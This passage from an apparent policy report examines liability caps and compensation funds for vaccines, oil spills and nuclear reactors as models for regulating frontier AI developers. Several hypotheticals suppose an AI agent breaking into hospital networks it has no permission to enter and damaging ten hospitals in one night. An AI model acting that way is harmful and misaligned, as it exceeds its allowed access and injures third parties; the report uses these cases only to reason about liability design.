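Critics of the Act dispute that regulation replaces the incentive that liability provided. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, argues that the Act removed the economic motive to make vaccines safe. In testimony to the Senate, Siri, a lawyer who has brought many vaccine cases, argued that long placebo-controlled trials make no financial sense for a company that cannot be held liable. Both are right about the incentive from liability, as the example above shows. Whether their conclusion about safety holds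 depends on how well the regulator and the market replace that incentive, which is an empirical question.

### More vaccine trials

Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) reported that three government policies had led companies to start about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. One was the 1986 Act, and the other two expanded demand for hepatitis B and flu vaccines. Finkelstein compared six diseases affected by the policies with unaffected diseases from 1983 to 1999.

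The 2.5-fold figure is an average over all three policies, so it does not measure the effect of the liability shield alone. The table uses Finkelstein's yearly counts to give a rougher comparison for the four vaccines the Act covered, setting the five years before the program opened in 1988 against the five years starting in 1988. The early tax on each vaccine roughly indicates how much litigation it faced.

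| Vaccine | Tax per dose in 1988 | New trials, 1983–1987 | New trials, 1988–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pertussis (in DTP) | $4.56 | 2 | 16 |
| MMR | $4.44 | 1 | 2 |
| Polio | $0.29 | 3 | 3 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.06 | 1 | 8 |

If relief from lawsuits alone had caused the increase, MMR trials should have risen nearly as much as pertussis trials, but they hardly changed. Some of the diphtheria and tetanus trials are probably pertussis trials counted again, because Finkelstein counts a trial of a combined vaccine once for each component.

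The pertussis vaccine differed from MMR because it badly needed replacing and a replacement was available. Japan had used acellular pertussis vaccines, which contain purified pieces of the bacterium and cause fewer side effects, since 1981. In the three years when American lawsuits were near their peak, from 1985 to 1987, companies started no pertussis trials at all. They started 14 in the next three years, and in the 1990s the acellular version, DTaP, replaced DTP. (Its protection turned out to fade faster, so it was not better in every way.)

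American makers adopted the safer design only after their liability fell, which is the best argument that the shield helped safety. But the lawsuits and bad publicity may also have persuaded them that the old vaccine had no future, and regulators and doctors wanted a better one. Without lawsuits, makers might have had less reason to begin the work. The history shows that a company can replace a harmful product while a flat tax pays for the injuries it causes, if buyers want the safer version.

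Finkelstein found no increase in earlier-stage research, measured by animal trials and patents. The quick response came mostly from established companies, which probably had vaccine candidates ready. This fits the pertussis case, in which relief from lawsuits helped bring a known design to market but did not produce new science.

Kim and colleagues used data on 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995 to separate the effects of the Act from those of policies that raised demand. Both increased production, but the demand policies had three to six times the effect, and only they increased vaccine development overall. After the Act, investment rose only for vaccines with a single maker. A government that wants safer products might therefore get more by promising to buy them than by limiting liability.

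### Lower prices and disputed safety

The Act lowered vaccine prices. Philipson and colleagues found that the price of DTP, excluding the tax, fell by 34% after 1988. The prices of the measles, mumps, rubella and MMR vaccines fell by between 22% and 31%, while the prices of DT and polio vaccines, which had faced few lawsuits, stayed level or rose. This pattern makes it likely that the fall in liability caused the price drops.

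They also looked for harm using the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a federal database in which anyone can report a health problem after a vaccination. The five childhood vaccines introduced before the program averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children and the eight introduced afterward averaged 9.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

DeLong, a finance professor, reached the opposite conclusion in *Is “Delitigation” Associated with a Change in Product Safety?* (2017). DeLong found that vaccines licensed after the Act had significantly more adverse events than older ones, and attributed the difference to the loss of the right to sue.

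Neither result is reliable, because neither study can separate how harmful a vaccine is from how readily people report problems after it. Reports enter VAERS without anyone checking whether the vaccine caused the problem, and new vaccines attract more attention than old ones, so they also attract more reports. In the figures that Philipson and colleagues used, DTaP had 8.4 reports per 100,000 children and the DTP it replaced had 4.4, though doctors regard DTaP as clearly gentler. Philipson and colleagues seem to have made DTP look safer than it was by dividing its reports by the number of all young children up to 2006, years after most had stopped receiving it.

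DeLong's method also cannot separate the Act's effect from other changes after 1988. It divides the gap between old and new vaccines into a part explained by measured differences and a remainder, which could reflect vaccines for new diseases, different age groups or better reporting. Every vaccine licensed after the Act belongs to the same period, so there is no comparison group.

Her other work gives more reason for caution. In 2011 she published a study linking vaccination rates in US states to autism, but much larger studies of individual children have not found this link. In 2019 a toxicology journal retracted her paper claiming that the HPV vaccine made women less likely to become pregnant, citing serious flaws in the statistics. The 2017 finding could still be right, but it needs independent confirmation, which nobody has supplied.

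In *Can ‘delitigation’ transform an industry?*, DeLong (2018) found that investors valued the licensing of a new vaccine more highly after the Act. This finding is easier to believe, and it is consistent with Finkelstein's view that the shield raised the profit from developing vaccines.

### Public monitoring

The Act required doctors and vaccine makers to report certain reactions, and the government set up VAERS in 1990 to collect the reports. The reports can't prove that a vaccine is dangerous, but researchers can use them to decide where to look. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *New white paper analyzes U.S. vaccine safety monitoring system and suggests improvements*, other parts of the system help determine whether a warning sign in VAERS reflects a real problem.

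The system worked well in 1999. Doctors reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies who had received RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus. Health officials suspended its use within a year of its approval, and the maker withdrew it. Merck tested a replacement in a trial of about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo, before the FDA licensed it in 2006. Merck had little to fear from lawsuits, so the trial is a strong counterexample to Siri's claim that the Act removed the reason for such trials. Regulators and customers who remembered RotaShield could also give a company a reason to run one.

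The reporting duty also replaces some of the disclosure that lawsuits force. Lawmakers who shielded AI developers from trials would need another way to learn about accidents and enough staff to investigate them.

### Petitions, settlements and delays

People had filed 30,096 petitions with the program by August 1, 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). Special masters and judges had resolved 26,670 of them, and about half of those, 13,310, ended in compensation. The fund had paid out about $5.7 billion, including $650 million to lawyers.

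The share of resolved petitions that the program compensated rose from 24% in fiscal year 1991 to 80% in 2025. The early figures include many old DTP claims, about a third of which succeeded overall. The program also dismissed 4,342 petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, after special masters had rejected test cases from thousands of families who blamed vaccines for autism. Because the table didn't list autism, those families had to prove causation themselves.

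Compensation often doesn't mean that anyone has established a link to the vaccine. Among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 that won money, 59% ended in a settlement, 36% in a concession by the health department and only 5% in a court decision. A settlement lets both sides avoid the risk of losing on causation, which is likely to be most uncertain for injuries outside the table. In all, the program compensated about two people for every million doses distributed in those years. (HRSA rounds this to one, but its own counts give 1.96.)

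Most of the recent petitions concern flu shots for adults. Many of these patients were injured in the shoulder because someone injected the vaccine in the wrong place. The health department added this injury to the Vaccine Injury Table in 2017. The vaccine maker can't prevent that mistake, and the person who gave the shot doesn't pay for the injury.

The Act requires special masters to rule within 240 days, but a petition now takes two to three years on average. The law still allows only eight special masters, although people filed 1,300 petitions in fiscal year 2025, up from 104 in 1997. In 2025, the program paid lawyers 45 cents for every dollar it paid to petitioners, up from 5 cents in 1993. That figure excludes the cost of running the program, but it is far lower than legal and administrative costs under the old system. Manning estimated that before the Act, companies spent between $7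 and $22 on those costs for every dollar that reached a victim.

The presumption of causation reduces disputes most for injuries listed in the Vaccine Injury Table, which is based on decades of medical research into millions of similar doses. An AI equivalent would have to list the harms presumed to be caused by a model, even though developers replace their models within months. It could probably cover only obvious cases, such as when logs show an agent breaking into a hospital's network.

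### Pandemic products

Vaccines and drugs for a declared emergency, including COVID vaccines, fall under another scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. A 2005 law gives their makers near-total immunity, with an exception for willful misconduct. The injured person must file within a year of receiving the product and meet a demanding standard of proof. The scheme pays nothing for pain and suffering or legal fees, and no court can review its decisions.

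HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,760 claims filed by June 1, 2026. Officials had decided 8,004 of them and found 149 eligible, or 1.9%, of which they had paid 90. The main program compensates about half of its claims. Weak claims and missing medical records explain some of this difference, but the rules surely account for much of it.

COVID vaccines can't move to the main program until Congress taxes them and the health secretary adds them by regulation. Companies have immunity under both programs, so they have no reason to press for the change. Lawmakers who shield an industry in an emergency may find it hard to improve what victims get in return later.

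### The $250,000 limits

In 1986, Congress limited payments for death and for pain and suffering to $250,000 each, and the U.S. Code still gave that figure in August 2026. If the limits had risen with inflation, they would be about $760,000 each. The main payments, for medical care and lost earnings, have kept up better with inflation because they are based on actual costs.

Representative Lloyd Doggett of Texas introduced bills in 2021 and 2023 to raise the limits to $600,000, tie them to inflation and allow more special masters. Neither passed. Vaccine makers already had their protection, and few families are affected. The Warsaw Convention's limit also lost value to inflation, but airlines could raise it by contract and eventually did, whereas vaccine makers are not parties to the petitions.

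The health secretary can change the table by regulation, as the Bruesewitz family found. The presumption that helps victims is therefore easier to remove or expand than the makers' liability protection, which only Congress can alter. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, said in July 2025 that the program was broken and that he would fix it. The same year, Representative Paul Gosar of Arizona reintroduced a bill to end the makers' protection and let people sue without going through the program.

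According to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026), Kennedy announced a plan in October 2026 that includes a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Paying for reports should produce more of them even if the vaccines don't change, so later comparisons like DeLong's will be even harder to interpret.

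If Kennedy added injuries to the table, the fund would pay more people, but the tax on vaccine makers would stay at 75 cents unless Congress raised it, and their safety incentive would not change. Gosar's bill would restore that incentive, but it would also bring back the uncertainty over causation that drove companies out of the market in the early 1980s.

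## Oil spills: capped strict liability at sea and offshore

Oil spill law is a stricter version of the bargain. The owner of a tanker or an offshore well must pay for a spill even if it took every reasonable precaution, and in return the law limits how much it pays. Most victims are outsiders, such as fishermen and hotel owners, so they are more like the hospital in the earlier example than airline passengers are. A treaty has applied this rule to tankers since 1975, and the United States has applied its own version since 1990. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 cost BP more than 800 times the American cap. Caps this low gave companies little financial reason to prevent the largest losses, but the evidence that they made companies careless is weaker than critics of the caps assume.

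### The tanker treaty

In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* polluted the coasts of England and France. The damage came to about 80 million francs, or $15 million, according to a French Senate report. France proposed new treaties, and in November 1969 delegates from 48 countries met in Brussels and adopted the Civil Liability Convention.

The International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC) makes the shipowner strictly liable for oil pollution. The owner must prove that any exception applies, according to a summary by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. IAPH, the international ports association, gives the original limit as 133 SDR per ton of the ship's size, up to 14 million SDR. For a ship as large as the *Torrey Canyon*, about 60,000 tons, that was roughly $8 million at the time, or half the damage from its spill.

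Under the original treaty, an owner lost the cap if the spill resulted from its own fault. This was close to the rule recommended in the theory section, because a careless owner paid in full and the cap protected only owners whose crews had made mistakes. In the 1990s, governments replaced the treaty with a version whose cap is much higher but harder to break. The victim now has to show that the owner personally intended the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that it would probably result, so an owner who merely neglects maintenance keeps the cap.

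The *Explanatory Note* (2025) from the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental body that compensates spill victims, sets out the current rules. A shipowner escapes liability only by proving that the spill was caused by war or a grave natural disaster, or entirely by a third party's sabotage or the authorities' neglect of lights and other navigational aids. Compensation comes in three layers, and the table gives their limits in dollars at the March 2025 exchange rate.

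| Layer | Who pays | Total available for one spill |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Liability Convention | Shipowner and its insurer | $6 million for the smallest tankers, rising with size to $119 million |
| 1992 Fund | Oil importers in 122 countries | $270 million, including the owner's payment |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil importers in 33 of those countries | $997 million, including both payments above |

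Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance up to the owner's liability limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. This deals with the judgment-proof problem up to the cap. The funds pay if the damage exceeds the cap, if the owner and insurer can't pay, or in some cases if the owner is exempt.

Suppose a tanker of 20,000 tons causes $250 million of damage. The convention limits its owner's liability to about $18.6 million. Under a voluntary agreement that the shipowners' insurers introduced, the owners of small tankers reimburse the fund until they have paid about $26.6 million in total. Importers pay the remaining $223 million, almost 90% of the damage.

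The importers' share gives them almost no incentive to hire safe tankers. Each company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pays a fixed amount per tonne, about four pence for 2024, whether the tankers it hires are well maintained or rusting. The treaty also bars victims from suing the charterer, the company that hired the ship, so an oil company has little liability under the treaty for choosing a bad tanker. Vaccine makers similarly pay the same tax however many people their products injure. If every business that rents AI agents paid into a similar fund, the contributions would have to vary with the agent's safety to give businesses a reason to choose a safer one.

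A ship's size is also a crude guide to the harm it can do. A small, old tanker can ruin a long stretch of coast, yet its owner has one of the lowest caps. A cap for AI developers that rose with the cost of training the model would have the same weakness, since a cheap model with access to hospital networks could do more damage than an expensive one without that access.

### Higher limits after disasters

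Three spills showed that the limits were too low. Oil from the *Nakhodka* reached Japan in 1997, the *Erika* sank near the French coast in 1999, and the *Prestige* sank near Spain in 2002. Steamship Mutual, an insurer owned by its shipowner members, reports that critics wanted the rules both to compensate victims adequately and to discourage substandard shipping.

IOPC Funds' *Revision of Maximum Amount of Compensation Available Under the 1992 Conventions* (2000) records a British complaint that the system had worked in some recent cases only because governments, insurers and, after the *Erika*, private companies had provided money for early payments to victims in difficulty. In October 2000, governments agreed to raise the limits by about half, effective November 2003. In May 2003, a few months after the *Prestige* sank, a conference in London created the Supplementary Fund, according to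 IMO's *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation*.

These reforms did far more for victims than for safety incentives. For the largest tankers, the owner's limit rose from 59.7 million SDR to 89.8 million. In countries that joined the Supplementary Fund, the layers paid for by oil importers grew from about 75 million SDR to 660 million. Shipowners later agreed to refund half of whatever that fund pays, which would restore some of their incentive, but no spill has yet been large enough to involve it.

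In all, IOPC Funds (2025) reports nearly 160 incidents and about $1 billion in compensation. The system has therefore worked well for moderate accidents, and the levy on importers has been small enough for them to accept. It has not yet had to cover a spill as large as the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill.

### The American law of 1990

The United States set its own rules after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 combines strict liability and compulsory proof of insurance or other funds with limits on liability (Congressional Research Service, 2010). A company escapes liability only by proving that the spill was caused solely by an act of God, an act of war or a third party's conduct. For each spill, the company responsible for an offshore well owed the whole cost of the cleanup, plus at most $75 million in damages for lost income, ruined property and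 harm to nature.

Under the U.S. Code, a company loses the cap if its gross negligence, willful misconduct or violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation caused the spill. Misconduct by its employees and agents counts too. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company must also report the spill and cooperate with officials to keep the cap.

The rule on violations makes this cap much easier to break than the tanker treaty's. As discussed in the theory section, a cap breaker for gross negligence gives a company no added reason to avoid ordinary carelessness. The American law partly solves this problem by exposing a company to full damages when a careless act breaks a safety regulation. This solution depends on detailed regulations, so a similar cap breaker for AI developers would do little until a regulator had written specific rules on testing and safeguards.

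Leaving cleanup costs uncapped also preserves an incentive to contain large accidents, which a cap on all liability removes. In the earlier example, an AI agent damages ten hospitals in one night, causing $700 million of harm. If damages were capped at $25 million but the developer had to pay the full $300 million cost of rebuilding the hospitals' systems, it would owe $325 million. A safeguard that stopped the agent after the first hospital would cut this to $55 million. Under a single $25 million cap on everything, the developer would owe $25 million with or without the safeguard.

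For damages above the cap, victims could claim up to $1 billion per spill from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the government financed with a tax of 8 cents on each barrel of oil. Offshore companies also had to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and killing eleven workers. The well leaked oil for 87 days. BP had hired Transocean to operate the rig and Halliburton to cement the well.

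If BP had kept its cap, it would have owed $75 million in damages on top of the cleanup. By December 11, 2010, the claims facility BP financed had paid more than $2.4 billion to over 164,000 claimants. An equal split of $75 million would have given each claimant about $460 and left nothing for environmental damage. The trust fund could have contributed up to $1 billion more.

BP waived the cap within weeks. PBS (2010) reports that a BP executive told a congressional committee on May 27 that the company expected to exceed the cap and would pay "all legitimate claims". In October, BP confirmed the waiver in court while denying gross negligence. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, give two main reasons. BP had little prospect of keeping the cap after President Obama publicly accused it of recklessness, and it had to protect its reputation with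 American customers. BP also held more than 1,500 deepwater tracts in the Gulf, and probably didn't want a fight with the government that regulated them.

The waiver may have cost BP little. Noah Hall, a law professor, told PBS he thought someone would find a violation that removed the cap, or victims would sue under state law instead. In 2014 a federal judge did find BP grossly negligent.

BP settled the federal and state claims over the spill for about $18 billion in July 2015, according to Smith (2015), in *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims*. A year later, BP put the spill's total cost at $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax deductions, Claims Journal (2016) reported. That total includes cleanup and penalties, which the cap never covered. But the natural resources settlement alone, which the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council puts at $8.8 billion over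 15 years, is 117 times the cap. BP was still paying in 2025, when it paid $1.2 billion, or 16 times the cap, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

The victims were lucky that the company that caused the spill was able and willing to pay. BP had revenues of $297 billion in 2010, while Transocean had $11.6 billion in 2009. A smaller operator would probably have gone bankrupt, and one with fewer customers and leases to protect might have insisted on its cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* notes that BP paid claims beyond what the law required, and raises the question of what would have happened had it refused. It also found that the cap and the trust fund might be enough for more common kinds of spill.

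### Did the cap make drilling less safe?

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, concluded that a liability cap far below the possible damage distorts companies' safety decisions. It found that the $75 million cap and the low proof-of-funds requirement gave oil companies "little incentive" to improve safety. *Who Should Pay for the Gulf Oil Spill* (Plummer, 2010), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, likewise argued that few things encourage risky behavior better than reducing its potential cost.

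In Marketplace's *BP report recommends stricter safety measures* (2011), Terrence O'Hanlon, a specialist in industrial risk, said a company could spend $200 million on an underwater vehicle that might stop a leak, or pay the "$75 million fine". His comparison omits the cost of cleanup, which the company would have to pay in full. It also treats the accident as certain. If a company had a 1% chance of ever needing the vehicle, the vehicle would have to save the company $20 billion when used to be worth buying. BP's bill suggests that a vehicle could save that much, but a company would buy one only if it expected a similar bill.

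The commission blamed the blowout on a series of mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, missed warnings, poor information sharing and a culture of complacency, and did not show that the cap caused it. It also found that responders in 2010 relied on the same blunt tools as in 1989: floating barriers, chemical dispersants and skimmers. Companies had faced unlimited liability for cleanup costs for twenty years, so the cap cannot fully explain why cleanup technology hardly improved.

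Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest a reason. Experiments show that people barely respond to changes in very small probabilities, and may hardly notice a tenfold reduction in a remote risk. A manager who assumes that a blowout won't happen isn't thinking about liability for one, capped or uncapped. This weakens any argument that relies on damages to prevent an AI catastrophe, including the argument against a cap. It applies less to measures that cost money every year, such as insurance premiums.

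### An indexed cap and failed bills

Congress had allowed the government to raise the cap for inflation, but for more than two decades nobody did. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014) raised it from $75 million to $133.65 million, effective January 2015, to account for inflation since 1990. By then, inflation had cut the cap's real value by about 44%. This was the first such adjustment, according to Reuters Events' *BOEM nearly doubles damage liability limit for offshore spills*.

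The cap rose to $137.66 million in 2018, the most the law allowed without new legislation, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Increase needed to keep pace with inflation*. The bureau raised it again in May 2023, to $167,806,900 (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, 2023). The bureau must review the cap at least every three years (*BOEM raises liability for oil spills from offshore facilities*, Journal of Petroleum Technology).

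Even the 2023 cap is less than 0.3% of what the 2010 spill cost BP. Consumer prices rose by about 80% in the years after 1990, while drilling moved into water a mile deep, where a leak is far harder to stop. Indexing preserved the cap's purchasing power but did not account for the growth in possible harm.

After the spill, the worst in American history, senators proposed raising the cap to $10 billion and the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish it, but neither became law. Opponents argued that insurers would stop covering offshore drilling and that small companies would have to leave the industry.

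### Lease bids and spill records

The best evidence that oil companies take liability seriously predates the 1990 Act. Opaluch and Grigalunas (1984), in *Controlling stochastic pollution events through liability rules*, studied the government's 1979 sale of drilling leases on Georges Bank, off New England. Companies were already strictly liable for offshore spills, so if they expected to pay for pollution, they should have bid less for tracts where a spill would do more harm. They did, and Opaluch and Grigalunas estimate that environmental risk lowered the total of the winning bids by 20%.

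This shows that companies estimate their liability years before any accident, as the economic theory assumes. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a company can bid less to allow for the cost of spills without preventing any. Some bidders may have feared delays and local opposition as well as damages. The government, as the seller, bore part of the cost through lower prices.

Maniloff (2018), in *An estimate of the producer cost of liability for oil spills*, found a much smaller effect from the 1990 Act. Congress passed the Act in response to a tanker accident, so its timing had little to do with conditions in oil and gas production. Maniloff therefore used it as a natural experiment to test whether the new liability reduced producers' expected profits, and found no evidence that it imposed substantial costs on them.

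A low cap is one possible explanation, since a company that owes at most $75 million for an unlikely accident has a small expected liability. Another is that producers could reduce their risk cheaply, in which case the Act might have improved safety. Maniloff's result is consistent with both, so it doesn't show whether the cap made producers less careful.

Large tanker spills have become much rarer since 1990, but a simple comparison of spills before and after that year cannot separate the effect of liability from the effects of other changes. The same Act that raised shipowners' liability also required double hulls on new tankers, set dates for retiring single-hulled ones, and required plans for responding to spills. Ports also tightened their inspections. Other countries make a poor comparison group because international rules soon required double hulls too.

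The timing could help separate the causes. Liability changed almost at once, while double hulls were phased in over about 25 years, so an early improvement among single-hulled ships would suggest a cause other than hull design. That cause could still be stricter inspection, or shipowners' memory of what the *Exxon Valdez* had cost Exxon, rather than liability.

American law now also sets a higher cap for a single-hulled tanker than for a double-hulled one of the same size, so an owner can lower its maximum liability by taking a precaution that anyone can verify. A cap for AI developers could work the same way, for instance with a lower limit for companies whose agents stop automatically when they reach a system they have no permission to enter. This would work only for precautions that are as easy to check as a second hull.

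### A reform with two tiers

Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed replacing the offshore cap with a scheme for losses too large for any company to pay. The leaseholder would be strictly liable for all direct losses from a spill, with no cap and no punitive damages. Victims could not sue its contractors, but the leaseholder could recover money from the contractors by contract. It would also have to prove that it could pay for a disaster the size of Deepwater Horizon, an amount they suggested setting at $20 billion.

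One argument for strict liability is that outsiders can't easily judge whether a deepwater operator was careful. Investigators of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout identified eight main causes involving three companies. Under negligence, a court would have to decide what each company should have done and how much its failure mattered. Cohen, in *Deterring Oil Spills*, a paper for the research institute Resources for the Future, makes a similar point about the resources courts need to apply a negligence standard. The same difficulty would arise if an AI agent caused harm after one company had trained its model, another had built tools for it and a third had set its permissions.

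The second tier is a yearly tax on the risk of losses the company could not pay. In their example, a well has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a loss above $20 billion, and the average loss in such cases is $50 billion. The company could pay the first $20 billion, so the tax is a thousandth of the other $30 billion, or $30 million a year.

The table applies these figures to a precaution that halves the chance of such a disaster. It treats the whole loss as damages and leaves out cleanup costs, which a company must already pay in full.

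| Rule | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| $75 million cap | $37,500 |
| $167.8 million cap | $83,900 |
| No cap, but the company can pay only $20 billion | $10 million |
| The same, plus a tax that falls when the risk falls | $25 million |
| No cap, and the company can pay everything | $25 million |

The company saves as much as society does under the tax, even though it could never pay for the worst accidents, but it saves almost nothing under either cap.

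The tax has to fall when a company becomes safer, however, or the precaution saves it only $10 million. A regulator would therefore need to know each well's chance of disaster and how much a new safeguard had reduced it. Yet Viscusi and Zeckhauser favor liability over regulation partly because the government lacks the expertise to judge drilling safety. They describe their numbers as purely illustrative and say that estimating the real ones would take considerable work. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe from frontier AI, so a tax on each model would be closer to a guess.

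The scheme would apply beyond oil to any activity with a catastrophic risk prominent enough for lawmakers to have enacted a cap. Compared with Trout's plan for AI, it would leave very rich companies fully liable and would charge the others for harm they could not pay for.

Jin and Kite-Powell (1999) argued on economic grounds for some limit on liability in tanker transport. Foreign independent owners carried about 70% of American oil imports, and owners who feared ruin could have sent their ships elsewhere. This argument is weaker for offshore wells, which can't move. For AI, its strength depends on whether developers could serve American customers from abroad without being subject to American courts.

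### The small operators' objection

Small drilling companies objected that a much higher cap would force them out of the Gulf, because insurers would not offer them enough cover. Requiring companies to prove $20 billion of resources would exclude most of them even if insurers stayed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that a high requirement reduces competition, but see no good reason to let a company risk a catastrophe it can't pay for. They also warn that simply abolishing the cap could attract more small companies, since bankruptcy would still limit what they paid.

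Boomhower's study of Texas wells supports their argument, since compulsory insurance there moved production from small drillers to larger ones with better records. The commission saw merit in both sides. It wanted a significantly higher cap but thought that small companies able to drill safely and pay for a large spill should be allowed to stay. It suggested phasing in the increase to give insurers time to adjust, encouraging small companies to work with richer partners, or creating a mutual pool that would collect premiums from all offshore drillers and pay for any member's spill.

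A pool can weaken each member's incentive to prevent accidents, because the others share the cost. To counter this, the commission proposed charging riskier companies more. That is easier in drilling than in frontier AI, because many drilling companies use similar equipment and inspectors can compare them. A pool of AI developers would have only a few members, so it would spread the risk less and one catastrophe could exhaust it.

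## Nuclear power: a cap with compulsory insurance

The owners of American nuclear reactors run a pool like the one the oil spill commission proposed. If an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers, the owner of every large reactor must help pay, up to a limit that also caps the industry's liability. The cap dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and Congress added the shared charge in 1975. Trout's plan for frontier AI copies most of this law. Price-Anderson makes more private money available for an accident than any other country's system, but its effect on how carefully owners run their plants is hard to measure, because no accident has been large enough to trigger the shared charge and a powerful federal regulator oversees every plant.

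### The cap and its renewals

In the 1950s, private insurers would cover at most $60 million of damage from a reactor accident. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on their liability. Congress capped it at $560 million per accident, with private insurance paying the first $60 million and the government the rest.

In 1975, Congress began shifting the government's share to the industry by requiring the owner of each large reactor to commit up to $5 million toward the damage from an accident at any plant. By November 1982, this requirement covered 80 reactors. Those commitments and the insurance of the plant that had the accident totaled $560 million, so the government no longer had to contribute for large plants.

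The table shows how the cap changed. The figures up to 2020 come from *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The 2025 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). From 1988, the charge includes a 5% surcharge for the largest accidents.

| Year | Insurance per site | Maximum charge per reactor | Cap per accident | Cap in 2019 money |
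|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $560 million | $5 billion |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | $560 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1988 | $200 million | $66 million | $7.3 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 2020 | $450 million | $138 million | $13.4 billion | $13.4 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $166 million | $16.3 billion | about $13 billion |

Inflation removed 70% of the cap's value in its first 25 years, and Congress more than restored it in 1988. The real value has fallen since then, partly because plants have closed and stopped contributing to the pool. Insurers have raised their maximum coverage 12 times since 1957, from $60 million to $500 million, but it is still worth less after inflation than it was then. The maximum charge per reactor has risen eight times since 1975.

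The airline and vaccine limits lost value for decades because nothing forced lawmakers to revisit them. But the NRC's authority to cover new reactors expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress used the renewals of 1975, 1988 and 2005 to make owners contribute more. In March 2024, it extended the authority by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power, complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that Congress did this without a hearing. The complaint has some force, because a 2021 draft of the NRC's report had recommended only ten years so that Congress could reconsider the law as reactors changed. If lawmakers ever cap AI developers' liability, an early expiry date would probably do more to keep the cap up to date than a promise to review it.

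Without such revisions, the cap for reactors under 100 megawatts is still $560 million, worth about a tenth of its original value after inflation. Their owners pay no shared charge, and the government covers damage between their insurance and the cap. A NuScale plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance. An AI law that applied only above a computing-power threshold could leave a similar gap just below it.

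### What victims have to prove

Congress capped liability in 1957 but did not change the burden of proof until 1966, and then only for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a release that the NRC considers substantial and likely to cause substantial damage outside the plant. After such an event, the owner and its insurers cannot argue that they were careful. Victims must prove only their injury, their financial loss and that the radiation caused both, which amounts to strict liability.

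The owner also cannot argue that the victims were partly to blame. A similar waiver for AI would stop a developer from blaming the hospital for its missing backups, the way the mock jurors blamed the shop owner for his.

The NRC decided that even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not meet the threshold. Residents who sued over radiation therefore had to show that the plant had breached a standard of care. A federal appeals court took that standard from the federal limits on radiation doses, and most other courts have done the same. An owner that stays within the limits gains nothing in court by reducing doses further, much as a doctor gains little by taking more care than local custom requires.

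Victims must always prove causation, which is very hard for cancer. Suppose a release exposes 100,000 people, 40,000 of whom would have developed cancer anyway, and causes another 1,000 cases. The chance that the release caused any one patient's cancer is only 2.4%, so all their claims fail under the "more likely than not" standard. A presidential commission concluded in 1990 that existing law would reject many deserving claims. But it opposed paying everyone who developed cancer after exposure, because owners would then pay for thousands of cancers they had not caused. Some harm from AI could be just as hard to trace, for example if a model slightly increased the number of successful frauds.

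The law does not lift the cap for recklessness. Victims of a large accident would therefore have no reason to spend years proving it, as the Lockerbie families did, but a reckless owner would have the same cap as a careful one.

### Who pays for an accident

An insurance company would cover only part of the cost of a very large accident. The table shows who would pay for each of three possible accidents at a plant with one reactor, assuming that the operators of all 95 reactors now in the pool contribute.

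| Damage to the public | Plant's insurers | Owner of the plant | Owners of the other 94 reactors | Nobody, unless Congress acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $9.4 billion | nothing |
| $56.8 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $15.6 billion | $40.5 billion |

The owner of the damaged plant pays the same charge as owners elsewhere in the country. In the $10 billion accident, that charge is 1% of the damage.

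Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a different owner and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a $10 billion accident. Each owner then expects to pay about $950,000 a year in shared charges, but only $10,000 of that is for accidents at its own plant. An owner that halves the risk at its plant saves $5,000 a year in charges and reduces the expected damage to the public by $500,000 a year. If every plant halves its risk, each owner saves $475,000 a year. The owners could therefore gain by together spending up to $45 million a year on an inspection body that halved the risk at every plant.

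No owner would pay alone to send engineers to another plant. Even if the engineers halved the risk there, an owner with one reactor would save only $5,000 a year, and a company with 20 reactors would save $100,000 because it pays 20 charges. The shared charge gives owners a reason to watch each other, but the benefit depends on whether they can organize inspections and make careless owners comply.

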